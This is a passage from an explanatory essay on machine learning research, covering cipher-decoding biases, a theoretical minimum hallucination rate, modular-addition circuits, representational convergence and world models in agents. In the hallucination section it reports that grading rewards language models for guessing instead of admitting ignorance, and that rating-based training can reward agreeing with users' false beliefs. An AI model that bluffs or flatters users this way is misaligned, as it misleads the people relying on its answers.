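| Decode a shift cipher | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

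A person who can shift letters by one place or by three can also shift them by two, but GPT-4 scored 82 percent on shifts of one, 76 percent on shifts of three and 2 percent on shifts of two. Sorting is a useful control. In a large sample of Internet text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in either direction (82 and 80 percent).

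With rare shifts, the answers were often unrelated to the input. GPT-4 decoded one sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the argument, because the less a model has learned about a cipher, the more its answer depends on which text is common in general. However, GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on rot-13, the most common shift in the sample, which fits the argument less well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the sample.

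These scores are out of date, but the prediction was about which of two tasks would be harder, not whether a model could do them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 92 percent for the most probable sentences to 47 percent for the least probable. It improved much more on rare versions of tasks, often matching its score on the common versions. The gap between rare and common versions returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i. Even though o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer version.

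Work published in 2026 supports the same conclusion, though mostly with smaller or older models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for writing better task instructions, which improved decoding most on the less common shifts. The instructions may have explained how to wrap around from z to a, which would have made the models less uncertain about the cipher and so should have reduced their bias towards common answers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked three small models which shift had produced a string of random letters. The letters gave no evidence for any shift, but every model favoured some over others. One of Google's Gemma models strongly preferred a single shift, while Meta's Llama model spread its preferences more widely and tended towards larger shifts. All three had learned to predict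 text, so that task alone does not determine which answers a model will favour. The training text also matters, and the network may too.

The training task predicts the direction of the errors better than their number. A short program that shifts one letter at a time would decode "owl" and "own" equally well. McCoy and colleagues follow Anderson in counting a system's computational limits as part of its problem. For a language model, they include the network's architecture among those limits, though Marr's division would place some of them in the machinery.

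### A minimum rate of false statements

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model, such as an invented birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum rate of such errors for base models that holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods. The derivation compares producing valid statements with telling valid statements from invalid ones.

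Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the second job, half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job too. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. It can go wrong in two ways:

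- **Accepting errors.** Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must therefore produce those errors at least a tenth of the time when it writes.
- **Rejecting valid statements.** Suppose a tenth of the statements in the source are ones the model rejects. If the model is *calibrated*, meaning here that it gives the rejected statements about the same total probability as the source does, they also make up about a tenth of what it writes. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. If errors vastly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that tenth consists of errors.

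Adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model that has to name a date can only spread its probability evenly, giving each date 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that threshold, the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half the test, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

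Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of 100 statements about birthdays concern people whom the sample mentions only once, about 20 percent of further statements will concern people it does not mention at all. A base model should then be wrong about birthdays at least 20 percent of the time. With 100 million training statements, the correction terms in the theorem lower this to about 18 percent for a calibrated model. The model could remember every fact it saw once and still have this error rate, because the estimate uses those facts only to measure how many others are missing from the training data.

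The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is true of birthdays, but not of the spelling of regular plurals, which a model can work out for words it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved a narrower version of the result that did not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if a model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up would lower its penalty. The proof uses nothing else about the model. It does not depend on the transformer architecture of current language models, and the same minimum error rate would apply to a system that produced whole documents at once. A system can avoid this minimum if it is not calibrated. For example, one that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements,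 although it is useless as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still hallucinate after later training because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way.

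"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

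The same reasoning applies to students and involves no hidden attempt to game the grading. But it only identifies the best policy under the rules. A model would adopt that policy only if developers trained it on such scores or used them to choose between versions. The survey of benchmarks makes this plausible, but an experiment that trained the same model under both grading schemes would be stronger evidence.

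### New problems and new machinery

Giving credit for abstaining changes the problem, because it changes which answer is best for a system that is unsure. A model can take advantage of this only if its machinery provides some internal signal of its own uncertainty. There is evidence of such signals. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Keller and Eisenmann describe a simple classifier that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, using only the activity in a middle layer of a small Llama model.

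Training on human ratings also changes the problem, sometimes for the worse. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can get a high rating for a false statement that the user already believes.

Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and not just probable text, and their intermediate steps let them use procedures that they could not fit into a single answer. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Both models had the necessary information, so the error came from the machinery. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports a dispute over whether reasoning models are still "just" next-token predictors. McCoy and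 colleagues instead consider every kind of training a system has had, which is more useful for prediction than either label. Considering both kinds of training, one would expect o1 to score better but keep some familiar weaknesses, as it does.

A language model with a search engine can look up facts that were missing from its training text, so the birthday argument no longer applies to any fact it finds. A program that decodes ciphers carries out the steps exactly, so it is as accurate when the answer is rare as when it is common. If a search finds nothing and the grading is unchanged, the model still has an incentive to guess, because a guess scores better on average than "I don't know".

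Some critics think architecture matters more than Kalai and colleagues allow. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination follows inevitably from the transformer architecture. It relies on a proof that no computable system can match every computable standard of truth. That proof covers all computer programs, so it cannot show that transformers are especially prone to hallucination. It is also compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a system could avoid hallucinating, since they do not count "I don't know" as an error. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that the architecture produces coherent text without understanding the world, and will still do so after developers have addressed the statistical causes. One could test this by training a transformer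 and a different kind of network on the same text. If the two are equally well calibrated, the bound sets the same minimum error rate for both, but either could make many more errors than that.

Recent models make errors that missing facts cannot explain. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Without web search, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 chose wrongly in 2.5 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the highest error rate was 3.4 percent. A lack of knowledge does not fully explain this improvement, because in 61 percent of the errors that Claude made with little reasoning,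 it had correctly answered both of the separate questions about the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training text overrode the deciding fact, much as a common word can override a correctly coded one. Their mathematical model almost guarantees this result, because it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. The simplest version of the idea, that models just favour famous names, also failed. If it were true, models should have erred more often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but they erred less often in every setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations link particular people with particular awards, posts or fields. They could not check how common those links were, because the companies do not publish their training text.

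## Whether different neural networks reach the same solution

Researchers can predict a network's likely mistakes from its training task, but two networks that make the same mistakes, or none, may still work differently inside. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody understands most of its procedures. Researchers have therefore studied small networks that solve one kind of arithmetic problem, where they can try to reconstruct the whole procedure.

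### Addition on a clock

Eight hours after 7 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. This is addition *modulo* 12, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. One way to compute it is by rotation. Each hour on the clock face covers 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to add in this way. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

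The trained network places each number on several circles at once. On circle k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × ka/113, and the network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On each circle, every possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer is at an angle of zero, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

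With only one circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. On circle 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands only 3° from the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113, so it scores 0.998. On circle 35, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, while the correct answer gets 5.

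Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's computation. The network did no better than chance without the five main frequencies, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 percent.

The network switched from memorising to rotating only if training included *regularization*, which in this experiment was a penalty on large connection strengths. A table of memorised answers is correct for all of the roughly 3,800 training pairs, but it doesn't solve addition in general. Developers usually want a network to solve the general problem, but the training data specify only the answers to the training examples. Whether a network goes beyond the data depends partly on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning process to reach some of the solutions that fit its training data rather than others.

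### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn to add may not all do so by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers to add modulo 59 and described a second method, which they call the "pizza" algorithm. They call rotation the "clock" algorithm.

A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network can get the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

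This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A pizza network needs its other circles to get their sums right. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of all sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

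The clock algorithm has to multiply, as the trigonometric identities show, whereas the pizza algorithm only needs absolute values. In a transformer, the *attention* mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the input, can multiply, and the other layers can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention strengths between zero and the normal level. The networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm below a certain strength and the clock algorithm above it. This boundary was higher for wider networks. Networks on both sides of it reached 100 percent accuracy on sums they had not seen in training.

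Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

As with cash registers, the problem determines the answers but not the procedure. According to Zhong and colleagues, the procedure depends on the network's architecture and partly on its random starting values.

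### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that an hour on a 12-hour clock is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum 7 + 8 leaves remainders of 0 and 3 respectively, and 3 o'clock is the only hour with both.

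A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons responds to a set of answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups respond to. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

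In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that clocks don't arise in practice. They studied hundreds of trained networks, as well as one that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock. Its first layer contained the same flat disc of midpoints as a pizza network. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a different shape, a *torus* (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate. Flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as one family.

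There is good evidence that "clock" networks have the same kind of first layer as "pizza" networks, but the claim that they share a single algorithm also depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their proposed algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. The networks use the same algorithm at that level of description but differ at the level of discs and tori, and predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires the finer description.

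Researchers can also disagree about which algorithm the same kind of network uses. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' analysis to other operations, including ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team trained networks on reordering under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method. So a report that two networks use different algorithms may partly reflect differences between the researchers who analysed them.

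Even networks with the same algorithm can spread it over very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. To measure how many neurons a network effectively used, they took the strength of each neuron's outgoing connections, squared the sum of these strengths and divided the result by the sum of their squares. Two neurons with equal strengths count as 2, but two with strengths of 3 and 1 count as 16/10, or 1.6.

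Standard training produced an effective count of about 154 neurons and left around 84 nearly unused. In such training, some neurons receive much larger corrections than others. Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to be equally large for every neuron, without changing their directions. The effective count rose to 254, while accuracy on unseen sums fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Networks used circles to add under every training method that got past memorising, but the effective number of neurons depended on the method.

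Circles also appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that receives images of numbers and generates an image of their sum. The network also encoded the numbers as periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities.

A network that learns several kinds of addition may reach a different solution from one that learns a single kind. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a finding that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same decimal addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Finding the month is addition modulo 12, and a network trained only on that task might well use a method that works like a twelve-hour clock. Llama learned the task alongside many other kinds of addition, and one general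 method can handle them all.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Nobody can write out the full procedure a large network follows, so researchers compare *representations* instead. A representation is the internal pattern a system uses to encode something, such as a network's vector (a list of numbers) for an image. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats images and text as the shadows.

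Two networks' vectors may differ in length, and their individual numbers rarely correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which items have similar vectors in each network. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest vectors in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest vectors in a language model. If two of those captions belong to two of the ten images, the score for that image is 0.2. The average score over all images is the *alignment* of the two models, which would be 1 if the neighbours always matched.

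Huh and colleagues first applied this measure to 78 vision models, which differed in architecture, training objective and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more aligned with each other than weak models were. They then compared vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with vision models, although the highest score was only about 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

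They suggested three pressures towards convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task rules some out.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it or something close to it.
- **Preference for simple solutions.** A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones. Huh and colleagues expect this preference to grow stronger with size.

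The first of these pressures comes from the problem. The other two concern the system that solves it, but they could still lead different architectures to the same solution.

Huh and colleagues also derived convergence for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such network makes the similarity of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations, which is

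log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b each make up 1 percent of observations, they would occur together 0.01 percent of the time by chance. If they occur together 0.08 percent of the time, the ratio is 8 and the pointwise mutual information is 3 bits. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, then the probabilities for images and sentences are the same, so the best image network and the best text network have the same similarities. The derivation doesn't depend on how either network is built.

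Real images and sentences don't match up one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences are hard to convey in an image, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected missing information to limit alignment, and found that longer captions increased alignment.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look more alike than small ones even when their representations are unrelated. One of the two reasons is width, the number of dimensions in a network's vectors. Many similarity measures compare the overall arrangement of all items, and even random vectors score above zero on them. This chance score grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions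 as there were items.

The other reason is that networks have many layers. Nobody knows in advance which ones to compare, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network gives 384 scores, and even if those scores were random, the highest would be well above the average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and reran the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5 percent of shuffled runs exceeded. If a pair of models scores 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

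They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common global measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. It stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Further tests showed that different models had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items differed.

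Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes, the idealised derivation implies that distances should match too, but the neighbour measure does not constrain them.

### From a thousand items to millions

One way the number of items affects the neighbour measure is by changing how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose a vision model and a language model have nothing in common. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbours, of which each model lists ten. Each neighbour on the language model's list has a 10/1,023 chance of also being on the vision model's list, so the two lists overlap by about 1 percent on average. With a million items, the expected overlap is only 0.001 percent. Chance therefore explains little of a score of 0.16, even with 1,024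 items.

The other effect matters more. With 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent of the collection. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will list them as neighbours of a car because nothing else is more similar. With millions of items, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car, so the two lists no longer overlap even though both are sensible.

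Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but added more items among which the models could find neighbours.

| Items to choose from | Expected by chance, ten neighbours | Measured, ten neighbours | Measured, nearest neighbour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
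| 15 million | 0.0000007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score for ten neighbours among 15 million items is about 12,000 times what chance would produce, so the two models' representations clearly have something in common. But identical representations would score 1 for any number of items. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the low score is not explained by the measure failing with millions of items.

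When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, alignment between vision and language stayed roughly constant as the collection grew. The models group items into similar broad categories but order the items within them differently. Better language models also aligned better with vision when the nearest 1 percent counted as neighbours, but this trend disappeared with ten neighbours among a million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement remaining after Gröger and colleagues' correction was coarse, because it came from ten neighbours among 1,024. That seems right, and it makes the two studies more compatible than they appear from their titles.

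Two other results count against full convergence. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. The upward trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or simple common sense, but alignment levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average alignment did.

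They also gave the language models much longer captions, to see whether missing information was the problem. Alignment rose at first but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the complete ordering of distances, it remained at 51 to 58 percent of the level that two good vision models reach with each other. Captions of 500 words can still omit visual details, so missing information may still play a part. But the plateau suggests that vision and language models organise the information they share differently.

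Some critics object to the hypothesis for philosophical reasons. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different kinds of data align, but denies that they could converge on the world itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a similarity score cannot show what a representation is about, because two networks might share a misleading correlation. If a vision model and a language model both associate cows with grass, their agreement partly reflects where people photograph and describe cows. One can predict that a third network will make the same association without determining what any of the networks represents.

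### What the networks have in common

Networks may reach the same solution because they solve the same problem, or because developers built and trained them in similar ways. We should expect a system with an unfamiliar architecture to reach a similar solution only if the first explanation is right. Existing models differ in too few ways for us to separate these explanations cleanly.

Most large models learn from the Internet, so they share a great deal of data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and a language model that never sees the photographs still learns from text by people with the same interests. Koepke and colleagues think this overlap is enough to explain agreement on broad categories. In Huh and colleagues' study, CLIP models, which learn from images together with captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did. Their alignment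 fell after further training to classify images. This suggests that training data and task affect alignment, even for networks with the same starting point.

Architecture also influences the solution a network reaches. Researchers have long compared vision networks with the brain by testing how well a network's activity predicts the responses of neurons to the same images. Networks that are better at recognising objects tend to predict those responses better, which suggests that the problem shapes the solution. But Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, note that networks with good architectures often predict the responses better than chance before any training, though usually worse than after it.

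Networks could also converge because developers use similar chips and copy the same successful designs, even if the problem has many other good solutions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many developers aim for humanlike systems, and that designs suited to the available chips are more likely to succeed.

The high agreement between two language models, or between two vision models, is also hard to interpret. One of the language pairs was a smaller and a larger OpenLLaMA, which differ in little except size. The match between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model is better evidence of convergence, since developers trained them with different objectives. Even so, the contrast with the low scores between vision and language models suggests that agreement depends heavily on a network's input. A network that predicts captions and one that processes photographs learn about the same world but solve different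 problems. Their failure to converge is therefore compatible with the idea that problems shape representations. It mainly counts against the stronger idea that learning about the same world is enough to make networks converge, even when they solve different problems.

One could separate these causes by training several architectures on the same task with data from unrelated sources, and training one architecture on several tasks. Such experiments are feasible with small networks, as Sager and colleagues showed for training methods, but the largest models are too expensive to train dozens of times.

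### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins offered a general reason to expect convergence. Their *contravariance principle* is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Huh and colleagues' argument about increasing the number of tasks is a version of the same idea.

For example, a lamp with three switches has eight possible switch settings. The lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when it is on. A task that specifies the lamp's state for two settings leaves 64 possible rules, one that specifies it for six leaves 4, and one that specifies it for all eight leaves 1.

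But an electrician could still wire that one rule in countless ways. Specifying more of the output can at best narrow the possible functions to one. After that, a harder task can rule out a mechanism only if something limits the mechanisms, such as the amount of wire. In clock arithmetic, the task already specifies every answer, yet networks still differ in their circles and their numbers of neurons. Cao and Yamins accordingly stated their principle for networks of a fixed size.

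Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about networks that are close to the smallest possible for their task. They distinguish two kinds of match between corresponding layers of two networks. In a *weak* match, rotating, stretching and shifting the first layer's activity gives the second's. In a *strong* match, the layers' artificial neurons correspond one to one, apart from differences in scale.

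Their first theorem shows when a weak match implies a strong one. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative inputs with zero. Each such neuron produces a kink at zero, which affects the next layer. If the second network used rotated mixtures of the first network's neurons, its kinks would be in different places and the next layers would no longer match. So if two adjacent layers match weakly, the neurons used for the task in the earlier layer must match individually.

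The theorem also relates matching to the difficulty of the task. If a network needs at least m of these neurons to do the task and has d of them in that layer, at least a share m/d must match. For a task that needs 80 neurons, at least 80 percent match in a layer of 100, but the theorem guarantees only 8 percent in a layer of 1,000. A second theorem shows that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a weak match at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

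Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable, and they mention a related proof by Nayebi about minimal systems that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks. The mathematics supports this conclusion for networks with little spare capacity. Large modern networks have plenty, so the conclusion applies to them only if training makes them behave like small ones.

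The theorems also bear on the other two pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed, greater capacity and a preference for simple solutions. Extra capacity makes it easier to express a best solution but also leaves room for more alternatives, so convergence in large networks depends heavily on that preference. Sager and colleagues' results suggest that the preference for simplicity is real but comes from the training method. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, standard training used an effective number of only 332. Equal corrections raised this to 2,046 on the same task. They also compared eight standard optimizers, the procedures that turn a network's errors into changes in its connections. Only one, which adjusts each neuron's corrections separately, spread the work over nearly the whole layer.

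### Equal outputs from different internals

A shared function is weak evidence of a shared representation. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which networks still matched in function even though their internal representations were not aligned.

Whether this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Sager and colleagues' two kinds of network behaved almost identically on ordinary sums. When the researchers deleted neurons at random, the networks that used nearly all their neurons performed better. When they retrained both kinds on subtraction, which needs the same circles in a different combination, the more concentrated networks learned about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left almost unused.

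## Whether capable agents must contain a model of their world

Networks can do the same task equally well with different internals, so good performance on one task may reveal little about what is inside a system, though good performance on many tasks could reveal more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reaches a wide range of multi-step goals nearly as often as possible, its behaviour encodes an accurate model of how its environment works. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

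The theorem bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent agents need a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by simply reacting to what they sense. Engineers have since built "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning to predict the results of their actions, and some of them handle many different tasks. Richens and colleagues asked whether such agents still learn how the world works.

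### What the agent has to be good at

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed *transition probability*. For example, a robot that pushes a stiff door might open it with probability 0.3. A *world model* here means estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on their errors. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other eventually, which rules out irreversible accidents.

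A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each repair step is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Here δ measures the agent's *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best achievable performance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

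### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the door opens by watching the robot's choices. The observer tells the robot to push the closed door ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or raise its right arm first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its first action therefore shows which alternative it is pursuing.

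| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms when the observer raises k to 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives 0.3, the door's actual probability of opening.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its competence limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore make mistakes at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4. It must switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete world model.

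### How accurate the model is

If the agent is competent at goals up to depth n, the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the right state and acting, and one for the result. The initial choice takes one more, so depth 101 allows 50 attempts. If p is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. The table gives the limit for other depths and levels of regret, again with p at 0.5.

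| Regret (δ) | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal agent on goals of depth 1,001 has the same limit on its model's error as an optimal agent on goals of depth 101. So even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals.

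Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the limit at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than p. An event with a 1 percent chance most likely never happens in 50 attempts, so an agent that treated it as impossible would still make every choice in this test correctly.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The result comes from one small artificial environment, but it suggests that the method can work even if an agent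 is not competent at every goal.

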